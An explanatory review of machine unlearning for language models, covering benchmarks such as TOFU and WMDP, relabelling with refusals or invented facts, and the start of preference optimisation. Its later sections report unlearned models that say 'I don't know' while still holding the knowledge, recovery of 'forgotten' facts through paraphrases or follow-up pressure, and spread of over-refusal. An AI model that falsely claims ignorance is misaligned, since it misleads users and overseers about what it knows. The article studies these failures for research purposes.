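# Preference Optimisation and Relabelling as Ways to Make Language Models Forget

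## What unlearning asks for and how it is measured

Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set. Researchers first developed the idea for simpler systems such as image classifiers. They now also apply it to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. These models learn from huge collections of web text and memorise parts of it. Two common ways to make a model forget are to train it on different answers to questions about the data to be forgotten, and to penalise its original answers.

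People want unlearning for reasons of privacy, copyright and safety. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right to have their personal data erased, and many machine-learning researchers think this right extends to models trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper by a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, describes that question as still under debate. Authors and publishers have sued AI companies over copyrighted text in training sets. A model that can troubleshoot laboratory biology might help someone make a weapon, so some developers want to remove that knowledge regardless of which documents it came from.

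### How a language model scores an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer *a* to a question *q* is the product of these steps:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × P(a₃ | q, a₁, a₂) × …

Suppose a model is asked which genre a certain novelist writes in, and the answer is "Historical Fiction", with each word being one token. Suppose also that the model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.6 and then gives "Fiction" a probability of 0.9 after "Historical". The full answer has probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. "Fiction" is easy to predict from "Historical", so nearly all the knowledge in this answer is in the first word.

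Products of many such probabilities become very small, so researchers use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Here the log-probability is ln 0.6 + ln 0.9, or about −0.62. Cross-entropy loss is the log-probability with the sign reversed, usually averaged over the tokens, which here gives 0.62 / 2 = 0.31. The loss is zero if the model assigns a probability of 1 to every token in the reference answer, and it grows without limit as the answer's probability falls towards zero.

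Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps that lower this loss. Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller set of chosen examples. For questions and answers, the loss normally counts only the answer's tokens, and the question serves as the prompt. Much of the difficulty of unlearning arises because the same weights take part in every prediction, so a step that changes one answer can also change the probabilities of answers outside the fine-tuning set.

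### The retrained model as the standard

Formally, unlearning divides the training set into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds everything else. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the aim as fine-tuning the original model until it behaves like the retrained model, one trained only on the retain set.

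Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so retraining twice will not produce identical models. The strict definitions of unlearning therefore compare distributions. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the field's terminology, gives two such definitions. Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution over model weights as retraining. Approximate unlearning may produce a distribution that differs from the one from retraining by up to some tolerance, and the definition leaves open whether to measure the difference in the weights or in the model's behaviour.

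Retraining from scratch fully meets the definition, but it is usually too expensive, because large models cost millions of dollars to train and deletion requests arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under a rule that allows 30 days for each request, so the model's owner cannot wait and handle them together.

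One weakness of the standard is that somebody has to decide what belongs in the forget set. To make an image model forget Spider-Man, one could delete only the copyrighted pictures or also delete photographs of people in Halloween costumes, and Bogen and colleagues see no obvious place to draw the line. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) concludes that how the target is constructed and which data are retained both affect the outcomes that papers report.

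Most methods in practice share one objective, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write in this form:

minimise (average forget loss on the forget set) + λ × (average retain loss on the retain set)

The retain loss is typically the ordinary cross-entropy on retain-set answers, so lowering it keeps those answers likely. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. Methods differ in the forget loss. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the cross-entropy to make the old answers less likely, but it tends to wreck the model when run for long. The objective doesn't include the retrained model, so a run can drive both losses low and still end up far from that standard, which only a separate comparison would reveal.

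### Removing the data's influence, or stopping the answer

The word "unlearning" covers both removal, which eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model, and suppression, which keeps certain content out of the model's answers. Bogen and colleagues argue that neither implies the other. A model that no longer outputs a fact may still encode it. Conversely, a model retrained from scratch without any document containing a given phone number might still produce that number, because it has learned from many others what phone numbers look like.

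When a user asks a retrained model about a person absent from its training data, the model will often guess, and the guess may be partly right. A model trained to reply "I don't know" will match the old answer less closely than the retrained model does. Yoon and colleagues point out that it therefore looks better on a test that only counts overlap with the old answer, although it behaves less like the retrained model, which is the standard. They also describe a case in which checking answers alone would mislead. A company trains a model on mathematical reasoning data that it had no permission to use and must later remove. Blocking the original problems is easy, but the data's influence persists if the model still solves other hard problems because of it.

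Researchers disagree about which goal these methods serve. The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists negative preference optimisation (NPO), which penalises the original answer, among the methods that aim at removal, and puts fine-tuning on refusals or incorrect answers under suppression. Yoon and colleagues would reserve the word "unlearning" for methods that come close to retraining, which excludes all of these. On their account, NPO lowers the likelihood of selected outputs, refusal training changes when the model declines to answer, and training on replacement answers overwrites one response with another. The two schemes conflict less than they appear to, because *SoK* sorts methods by what their designers intended, while Yoon and colleagues sort them by what they guarantee. *SoK* also reviews findings that many methods meant for removal act like suppression in practice.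 Under either scheme, establishing whether a particular run removed anything requires a test.

Superficial forgetting means that a model stops giving the answer when asked directly, but the knowledge can still be recovered, sometimes just by rewording the question. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software framework for testing unlearning, cites an experiment in which simple paraphrases of the input raised "unlearned" models' scores as much as tenfold. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the term more narrowly, for a model that drops one phrasing of a response while equivalent phrasings stay as likely as before. It contrasts this with deep forgetting, in which all reasonable paraphrases become less likely. In one of its experiments, the outcome depended on the model's training history, with four training sequences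 leading to superficial forgetting and two to deep forgetting. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) conjectures that existing methods generally suppress sensitive outputs while the model's hidden states (its internal activations) retain the knowledge.

### TOFU: two hundred invented authors

To compare an unlearned model with a retrained one, an experimenter must know exactly where the model learned a fact and be able to retrain it without too much compute. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) meets both requirements by using invented data. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictional authors, each with 20 questions and answers, for 4,000 pairs in all. A first version, made with a loose prompt, was too uniform, with most authors born in the 1970s and book titles full of "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". For the final version, the researchers fixed attributes such as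 birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations in advance, and took title words from a database of real books.

The experiment then has three steps. The researchers fine-tune an ordinary language model on all 4,000 pairs, which teaches it the authors. For Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, average word overlap with the correct answers rose from 0.36 to 0.98. They fine-tune a second copy on the retain set only, and this copy plays the part of the retrained model. Finally they apply an unlearning method to the first copy and compare it with the second. The forget set comes in three sizes:

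| Split | Authors to forget | Forget-set questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 |

Three further sets of questions test whether unlearning has damaged other knowledge. They cover the other invented authors, real authors, and general facts about the world, in order of increasing distance from the forgotten material. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) lists their sizes as 400, 100 and 117 questions, respectively.

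Maini and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of this convenient setup. The model learns TOFU's fictitious authors in a short fine-tuning run, whereas most of what people want removed from real models comes from pretraining, the long first stage of training on web text. Success on TOFU is therefore mainly evidence about forgetting recently added facts.

**Truth ratio.** The basic measurement asks how strongly the model prefers a correct answer to incorrect ones. One of the invented authors, Carmen Montenegro, writes historical fiction. Because the model trained on one exact wording of that answer, the test uses a paraphrase ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and sets it against five false versions in the same form, one of which names romance. To keep long answers from looking improbable merely because they are long, each probability is raised to the power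 1/(number of tokens), which gives a typical per-token probability. Then:

truth ratio = (average per-token probability of the false answers) ÷ (per-token probability of the paraphrased correct answer)

Some invented numbers illustrate the ratio. If the original model gives the correct paraphrase 0.70 and the false answers 0.14 on average, the ratio is 0.2, and the model clearly knows the genre. A retrained model might give 0.30 and 0.27, a ratio of 0.9, which shows almost no preference. If an unlearning method goes too far, the model might give the correct answer 0.01 and the false ones 0.25, a ratio of 25. Like the original model's ratio, this is far from the retrained model's, and an observer could infer from it that someone had deliberately suppressed the true answer.

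**Forget quality.** A single truth ratio shows little, since a retrained model will guess some answers correctly. Forget quality therefore uses a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the distribution of truth ratios across all forget-set questions under the unlearned model with the distribution under the retrained model. For each value of the ratio, the test compares the share of each model's questions that falls below it, and it finds the largest difference between the two shares. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A tiny p-value means that the two models are easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues read a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, and Maini and colleagues use the same threshold.

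The measure gives sensible results where the answer is known. Maini and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on 90, 95 and 99% of the data, none of which had learned the forget-set questions being compared, and got p-values between 0.77 and 0.99. Comparing the model trained on all the data with the one retrained on 90% gave about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. But a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to find a difference, and the test is less sensitive with fewer questions. By the formula in the TOFU paper, the largest gap that still passes is about 0.10 on the 10% split and about 0.30 on the 1% split, so the same threshold is much more lenient when there are only two authors to forget.

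A ruined model that outputs gibberish can also pass the forget quality test. It may assign equally low probability to true and false answers, and its truth ratios can then resemble the retrained model's. The benchmark therefore always pairs forget quality with a second score.

**Model utility** is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three from each of the three damage-checking sets. On each set, the first is the probability of the correct answer. The second is ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the model's answer reproduces in order. The third is one minus the truth ratio, with a floor at zero, so that higher is better here too. A single low value reduces the harmonic mean much more than the ordinary average. If eight of the numbers are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

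Later papers do not always keep to these definitions. *TULIP* (2026) uses "model utility" to mean average ROUGE-L recall alone, so its figures are not comparable with the original figures. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) keeps both scores but chooses training settings by the harmonic mean of the two, which rules out runs that barely forget and runs that badly damage the model.

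### Two other benchmarks, and two families of method

MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, tests whether a model can forget real text, either BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, using both the original passages and questions about them. Its six criteria are no verbatim recall, no recall of the content, no sign that the text was in the training set, preserved performance elsewhere, the ability to handle large forget sets, and the ability to handle successive requests.

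*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-choice questions (1,273 on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry) used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. An unlearning method succeeds if it lowers a model's accuracy on these questions without reducing its performance elsewhere. There is no retrained model to compare with, so WMDP measures suppression of a capability.

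The methods that follow define the forget loss in one of two ways. Relabelling keeps the forget-set questions, replaces their answers (for example, with "I don't know" or an invented alternative), and fine-tunes on the new pairs with ordinary cross-entropy. Preference optimisation penalises the original answer directly. In its standard form, it measures that penalty against a frozen copy of the model from before unlearning, called the reference model, and it may also supply a preferred answer.

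## Fine-tuning on replacement answers

*A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists relabelling as a separate family of unlearning methods. Researchers have tried four kinds of replacement answer: text that a model with no knowledge of the topic might produce, refusals, randomly chosen answers, and invented facts.

For a question q and a replacement answer b of |b| tokens, the loss is the cross-entropy −(1/|b|) × ln P(b | q), usually with a retain loss added. Maini and colleagues used this length-averaged form when they originally taught models about TOFU's fictitious authors, while other papers sum over the tokens.

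This loss has an advantage over gradient ascent because it cannot fall below zero, and the updates shrink as the model learns the new answers. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, since it can always gain by making the old answer less likely. Relabelling also trains the model on fluent text throughout. *ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this the main case for new answers, arguing that pushing down the probability of particular tokens disturbs the prediction of the tokens after them, so the output loses coherence.

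The disadvantage is that the loss does not include the old answer. The old answer's probability falls only because the probabilities of all possible answers must add up to one.

### Generic text

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. Reversing the loss did not work well for them, and they give two examples of why. When "Harry" follows "Hello. My name is", penalising "Harry" mostly damages what the model has learned about the phrase "my name is". After "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the original model puts almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione", so penalising "Ron" just switches the answer to "Hermione".

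They therefore wanted to replace every token in the books with the token that a model not trained on Harry Potter would have predicted at that point. They call this the generic prediction and estimate it by combining two techniques.

The first technique begins by training a copy of the model further on Harry Potter. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned it for three passes over the books (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. This reinforced model tends to refer to the novels even without a cue, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. If it scores a token higher than the original model does, that token is probably specific to the books.

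The scores in question are logits, the raw numbers that a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 2.7. The formula for the generic prediction is

v_generic = v_baseline − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

Here v_baseline and v_reinforced are the two models' logits, and α sets the strength of the correction (5 in the paper). ReLU keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that reinforcement raised. The highest-scoring token in v_generic becomes the new training label.

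Suppose the text describes Hermione clutching at somebody, and the next word in the book is "Ron". With invented logits, the calculation runs as follows:

| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ron" | 10 | 13 | 3 | 10 − 5 × 3 = −5 |
| "her" | 7 | 7.2 | 0.2 | 7 − 5 × 0.2 = 6 |

The label becomes "her", which is also the label that Eldan and Russinovich show for such a passage in their training data.

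The formula fails in two situations. First, the original model might rank "Ron" above "Hermione" while the reinforced model, which has learned more of the plot, ranks "Hermione" higher. The correction then lowers "Hermione" and widens the lead of "Ron". Second, when the passage already names several characters, the original model gives the continuation such a high probability that further training hardly changes the logits, so there is little or no increase to subtract.

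To deal with such cases, they added a dictionary. They gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list expressions peculiar to the books, each with a generic counterpart that would fit the same text. "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball" and "Harry" became "Jon". The merged dictionary had about 1,500 of these anchor terms. A program then used it to translate each block of text and ran the original model on the translation. Given "Jon studies ___", the model is unlikely to predict "magic". Its logits on the translated text replace v_baseline in the formula.

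Translating anchor terms can make the training data inconsistent. The sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'" would yield training data in which Harry introduces himself as Jon, and models trained this way did write inconsistent text. To address this, Eldan and Russinovich exclude an anchor term from the loss from its second appearance in a block onward, and lower the logits of replacement names whose originals have already appeared. The program must also track token positions, since "Hogwarts" and "Mystic Academy" may differ in their number of tokens.

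Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on 512-token blocks, with the untranslated books as input and the generic labels as targets. This trains the model to continue text containing "Harry", "Ron" and "Hermione" as though the names had no special meaning, and about 150 gradient steps were enough.

The whole run took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for pretraining Llama-2-7B. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.224 to 0 within 120 steps, while that of "the" rose from 0.086 to 0.574. General ability declined slightly. Accuracy fell from 0.439 to 0.416 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and barely changed on the commonsense test WinoGrande (0.663 to 0.665). Both techniques contributed. Using the reinforced model alone failed to remove knowledge as basic as who Harry's best friends are. Using the dictionary alone could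 achieve the same level of forgetting, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge then dropped to 0.40.

Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with a familiarity score, based on how many Harry Potter details the model reveals when it completes a prompt. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspected that this measure favours the method, because a high score requires names from the books and the training had steered the model away from those names. They had GPT-4 write trivia questions instead. On short-answer trivia the unlearned model did better than the original, and on two-choice questions the gap between them was small. They also found that familiarity had dropped in neighbouring topics, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films, which the general benchmarks had not revealed.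 *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Knowledge?* (2025), an audit of several unlearned models, reports an exchange in which the Harry Potter model denies a fact about the series and then states it.

The trivia result is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model lost the books. Fine-tuning taught it to continue narrative passages generically, and this carried over only weakly to answering questions. The approach also depends on distinctive vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich expect difficulty with non-fiction, where the target may be an idea with no special name to put in a dictionary.

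### Refusals

When a user asks the Harry Potter model who Harry Potter is, it answers that he is a British actor, writer and director. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) argue in *Large Language Model Unlearning* that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one like this. The simplest way to get no answer is IdkNLL, which replaces every forget-set answer with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. Its loss on a question is the cross-entropy of that refusal.

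In practice, training uses many different refusals. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the standard method, which pairs each question with a refusal chosen at random from 100 templates and uses a retain loss to protect other answers. Zeng et al. (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, had another language model write 1,000 refusals because they expected a single fixed reply to degrade the model. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses 100 refusals as the preferred answers in a preference loss, and gives the similar reason that a model trained with one template overfits to one phrase.

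Using more varied replacement answers raises the lowest loss the model can reach. If 100 templates are equally common and nothing in the question predicts which one comes up, the model can do no better than give each a probability of 1%. The loss per answer is then ln 100, or about 4.6, before dividing by length. A training loss that levels off above zero therefore does not indicate failure.

IdkNLL, a form of refusal training, takes little compute, and the developer knows in advance what the model will say. In *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal training took about 2 minutes per target person, compared with 8 minutes for gradient ascent. They used RWKU, a benchmark of 200 real public figures whom models know from pretraining. Refusal training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on questions about the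 targets from 0.923 to 0.517.

The usual side effect is over-refusal, in which the model also declines questions it should still answer. Accuracy on the retain set fell from 0.921 to 0.741 in the same run. Ye and colleagues found that most of this loss came from items in question-and-answer form, the same form as the refusal training data, and concluded that the refusals had spread to unrelated questions. This is a milder fault than lost knowledge, and they suggest that some extra fine-tuning on unrelated questions can partly repair it.

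IdkNLL can also conflict with the definition of unlearning. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, point out that a refusal is the right target only if the retrained model would also refuse, and often it would guess instead. Suppose the retrained model declines a question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. If IdkNLL raises the refusal rate to 98%, all other answers share 2% of the probability, compared with 90% in the retrained model. The two models then differ by at least 88 percentage points on this question, however good the rest of the training is. Cong and colleagues prove more generally that if the retrained model gives a set of answers probability ρ, and the unlearning method reduces that probability to α or less, the distance between the two models is at least ρ − α.

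EASE drops fixed targets altogether. It trains two small helper models, one on the forget set and its close neighbours and one on the neighbours only. When the main model answers a question, EASE subtracts the first helper's logits and adds back the second's. This resembles the Harry Potter formula, but EASE applies the correction while the model is answering and leaves the model's original weights unchanged.

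### Random and mismatched answers

Random labels require even less thought about content. Yao and colleagues paired harmful questions with answers to unrelated, harmless ones. For each harmful question x, their loss averages over a set Y of such answers:

mismatch loss(x) = (1/|Y|) × Σ (cross-entropy of y given x), summed over all y in Y

A model that minimises this loss spreads its probability evenly over the unrelated answers so that, as intended, the question no longer predicts the reply.

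Yao and colleagues never ran it alone. They combined it with gradient ascent on the harmful answers and with a third term that kept the model close to its original behaviour on normal prompts. Their comparison therefore measures what mismatched answers add to gradient ascent. For OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the results were as follows:

| | Original | Gradient ascent | With mismatched answers |
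|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies to the unlearned prompts | 47% | 1% | 6% |
| Share of distinct tokens in those replies | 0.787 | 0.118 | 0.832 |
| Quality score on normal questions | −3.599 | −3.838 | −2.982 |

Gradient ascent alone left the model repeating single characters. Adding the mismatched answers made its text varied again and raised the score of its answers to normal questions above the original model's. Yao and colleagues think the mismatched answers help because, though random, they are grammatical, so the model still trains on ordinary language. They attribute the margin over the original model to chance in sampling. The benefit was less clear on Llama-2-7B, where the quality score rose from −4.252 with gradient ascent alone to −3.438, but the share of distinct tokens fell from 0.953 to 0.240.

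Random labelling is now used mainly as a baseline. *To Forget or Not?* (2024) and *FIT to Forget* (2026) both include it in their comparisons. In *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) build a larger system around it, training a small add-on module with cross-entropy on either random task labels or "I don't know". They call this "preference optimization", which can mislead because the loss doesn't use rejected answers.

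One of their baselines, which also relabels by shuffling or refusal, shows that forgetting can be incomplete. The task was to sort users' requests into 150 categories, and the model had to forget three groups of categories one after another. Accuracy on the examples to be forgotten started at 100%, then was 26% (±15 points over three runs) after the first deletion, 60% after the second and 56% after the third. Relabelling did little damage to the retained categories, where accuracy stayed at 99%.

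A randomly chosen answer is also of little use to the person asking. Yao and colleagues accept this because they assume the developer has examples of bad output but no budget for writing good replies. They argue that for such a developer, stopping harmful answers matters more than producing helpful ones.

### Invented facts

The fourth substitute is a false answer that fits the question. If the model knows that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine, it is trained to answer with another city. Researchers call this counterfactual tuning, and its loss is the cross-entropy of the invented answer or of an invented passage. Another language model usually writes the replacements. *CiPO* (2026), which uses them in a preference loss, includes the instructions given to the model that writes them. The new answer must be plausible, change every relevant fact, avoid hinting at the original and be no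 longer than the original.

Fine-tuning on replacement answers keeps the model's replies fluent and on topic, and it doesn't teach a refusal habit that could spread to other questions. The result also seems closer to a retrained model, since both give wrong but sensible answers. The resemblance is imperfect because a retrained model spreads its guesses over many cities, while cross-entropy training on a single invented answer pushes that answer's probability towards 1.

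Ye and colleagues measured the side effects of this. They define retain cost as the drop in accuracy on the retain set divided by the drop on the forget set, so a retain cost of 1 means the model lost as much accuracy on unrelated questions as on the targets. They also ran HaluEval, a test of hallucination (the tendency to state false things as fact), on material unrelated to the forgotten people. In the last column below, higher is better.

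| Model and training | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Retain cost | Score on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | 0.708 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.657 |
| Refusals | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.851 |
| Invented facts | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.382 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.799 | 0.825 | – | 0.819 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 | 0.772 |
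| Refusals | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 | 0.764 |
| Invented facts | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 | 0.706 |

On Llama-3, training on invented facts gave the worst results on every measure. The Mistral figures need more careful interpretation, because retain accuracy was slightly higher after training on invented facts (0.590) than after training on refusals (0.574), and the cost of 1.60 is so high mainly because the model forgot so little. The refusals were also presented as question-and-answer pairs and the invented facts as passages of text, so some of the difference may be due to format rather than content.

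Ye and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that invented facts contradict one another. If a language model writes each passage separately, one may have King born in Beijing and another in London. Contradictions can also be indirect, as when changing a man's father and grandfather independently produces an impossible family tree. To measure the effect on training, Ye and colleagues computed each passage's gradient, the direction in which training on it would move the weights, and compared the gradients in pairs. Fewer than 10% of pairs conflicted among true passages, compared with nearly half among invented ones.

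They then built a consistent set. For each person, they extracted a list of attributes, had a language model change them together under logical constraints, generated 500 passages from the altered profile and rejected any that departed from it. Opposing gradients almost disappeared, and the average cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 for identical directions, rose to 0.694. With consistent data only, accuracy on the forget set was 0.376, compared with 0.488 for the unconstrained data. Accuracy on the retain set was almost the same (0.566 and 0.572).

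Ye and colleagues tested mixtures of the two sets and found that forgetting improved sharply only once all the contradictory passages were gone. They conclude that even a small share of such passages spoils the result. By their own measure, however, the retain cost relative to the original model's scores falls more gradually, from about 0.80 with unconstrained data to 0.69 when 90% of the data is consistent and 0.65 when all of it is. Consistency therefore helps, but the retain cost is still well above the 0.44 for refusals. The smaller differences are uncertain because these runs used a single random seed.

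The second explanation is that a model trained on falsehoods about some people becomes more likely to state falsehoods in general. The HaluEval scores fit this, with a large drop on Llama-3 and a smaller one on Mistral. The improvement after refusal training on Llama-3 is probably spurious, because Ye and colleagues traced it to over-refusal, which the test happens to reward. They consider the spread of fabrication the more serious of the two faults, since developers spend heavily to make models even slightly more truthful. The consistent data still carries this risk because its training targets are false, and preparing it takes work that refusal training does not require.

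### Why a low loss does not mean erasure

All four replacements leave the same gap between what the loss measures and what unlearning requires. Take a single question and suppose that three complete answers share all the probability. The original has 0.90, a paraphrase of it 0.08 and "I don't know" 0.02. The refusal loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91. Now raise the refusal's logit by 7.8 and change nothing else:

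| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.018 |
| Paraphrase | 0.08 | 0.002 |
| "I don't know" | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The loss falls to 0.02, so by that measure the training is nearly complete. But the original is still about 11 times as likely as the paraphrase, the same ratio as before. If a multiple-choice format then rules out the refusal, the other two probabilities return to 0.92 and 0.08.

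Gradient descent does not have to take this route. A step on the logits also lowers the original answer's logit, and by more than the paraphrase's, because the decrease is proportional to each answer's probability. But if the refusal ends at 0.98, the loss is the same whether the model has lost the fact or still has it and has learned to refuse. The retain loss does not help, because it covers other questions. The same is true if training favours an invented city or a random sentence instead of a refusal.

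Adding paraphrases to the training data closes only part of the gap. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* treats this as a problem of scope. Cong and colleagues note that if training suppresses too few wordings, the others can still reveal the fact, and if it suppresses too many, it also removes answers that the retained data supports. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) makes a related criticism, arguing that deletion methods that use cross-entropy suppress particular sequences of tokens.

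### Whether "I don't know" is honest

If a model says "I don't know" while the fact is still available to it, the statement is false. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, tested how often this happens. They call an unlearned model dishonest if it confidently reproduces forgotten knowledge, makes up a substitute, or stops refusing when someone rewords the question or mildly presses it. Training on invented facts and the Harry Potter method both fail this standard by design. A retrained model might fail it too, since it sometimes guesses, so honesty in this sense is a separate goal from matching the retrained model.

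Gu and colleagues worked with the biosecurity questions from WMDP, the benchmark of hazardous knowledge. They first measured accuracy on the multiple-choice version, where chance is 25%. Then they put about 1,200 questions in open form and counted refusals. Whenever the model refused, they followed up with "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" A "yes" or a second refusal counted as standing by the first reply. The refusal method they tested, IDK+AP, is a form of fine-tuning on refusals. On Llama-3-8B it gave these results:

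| | Original model | After refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 71.09% | 70.70% |
| Open questions refused | 5.92% | 15.01% |
| Refusals upheld when asked again | 94.12% | 35.46% |
| Refused both times (product of the two rows above) | 5.6% | 5.3% |

The model could still pick the right answer as often as before, so most of its new refusals concealed knowledge it still had. After one follow-up question, it refused no more often than the original model.

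The wording of the training data may explain some of the collapse. The refusals Gu and colleagues wrote for this method include "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism", which states a policy rather than claiming ignorance. A model trained on such refusals could truthfully answer "no" when asked whether it is sure it doesn't know, and the test would count this against it. The accuracy figures are the stronger evidence because they do not depend on the follow-up question.

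Another of their tests adds a fifth option, "I don't know", to each multiple-choice question. To check whether the model responds to the meaning of that option, they replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. On Llama-3-8B, a model unlearned by negative preference optimisation chose "I don't know" 71.01% of the time and the weather sentence 71.12% of the time, so it was just avoiding the first four options. In another run, they shuffled all five options, and both rates for this method fell to just under 20%, about what chance would give. A high rate of "I don't know" answers is therefore weak evidence unless the test includes such a control.

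Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, removes the knowledge first and teaches the refusal afterwards. It starts from a model unlearned with RMU, a method that pushes the model's internal activations on hazardous text towards a random direction. That model scores near chance but tends to make things up, and it refused only 1.36% of the open questions. The researchers then gave it 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons a particular man has in his brain, with an instruction to admit ignorance. They recorded the activations just before each reply and averaged them into a refusal direction r. Further training on the forget text minimises

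average over tokens of ‖activation − c × r‖²

where c is a scaling constant, together with a heavily weighted retain loss. The target is thus an internal state associated with refusing, and the model does not train on any particular wording.

On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, they compared this with refusal fine-tuning applied to the same RMU model:

| Training after RMU | Open questions refused | Refused both times |
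|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |

Multiple-choice accuracy with ReVa was 30.56%, down from 64.70% in the original model, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.5 to 57.56. Training took about 6 minutes, compared with 211 for IDK+AP.

The order of the two steps matters. When Gu and colleagues skipped RMU and applied only the refusal direction, accuracy stayed at 64.73% and the model refused 2.43% of the questions. ReVa pushes all forget-set text towards the same refusal state, regardless of whether the model can still answer a particular question. Its refusals are mostly honest only because RMU had already brought accuracy close to chance.

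*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) makes a similar separation for models that handle images as well as text. The method first suppresses the answer, then trains the model on its own replies, which a frozen copy scores under an instruction to treat the fact as unknown. If a reply has already begun the answer, the copy can still complete it, so the method removes the forgotten tokens from the copy's predictions before the model learns from them.

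ReVa's refusal rate also fell under repeated questioning, from 63.98% to 25.49% over five rounds of reworded follow-ups. In the multiple-choice test, the model still chose "I don't know" less than a tenth of the time.

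## Training on a preferred and a rejected answer

Relabelling leaves the old answer out of its loss, so a model can reach a low loss and still retain the fact. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) includes both answers in the loss and trains the model to favour the new one over the old. Unlearning researchers borrowed DPO from AI developers, who use it to teach chatbots which of two replies people prefer.

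### From human choices to a loss

Each training example consists of a question q, a preferred answer a⁺ and a rejected answer a⁻. In ordinary use, the model writes two answers and a person picks the better one. The older way to learn from such choices, reinforcement learning from human feedback, takes two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They assume that the scores predict people's choices as follows (the Bradley–Terry model):

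P(a person prefers a⁺ to a⁻) = σ(r(q, a⁺) − r(q, a⁻))

The sigmoid function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns any number into a probability, so equal scores give 0.5 and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty of strength β for differing from the reference model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The model that best balances score against drift has a known form, in which π is the usual symbol for a model's probabilities:

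π_best(a | q) = π_ref(a | q) × exp(r(q, a) / β) / Z(q)

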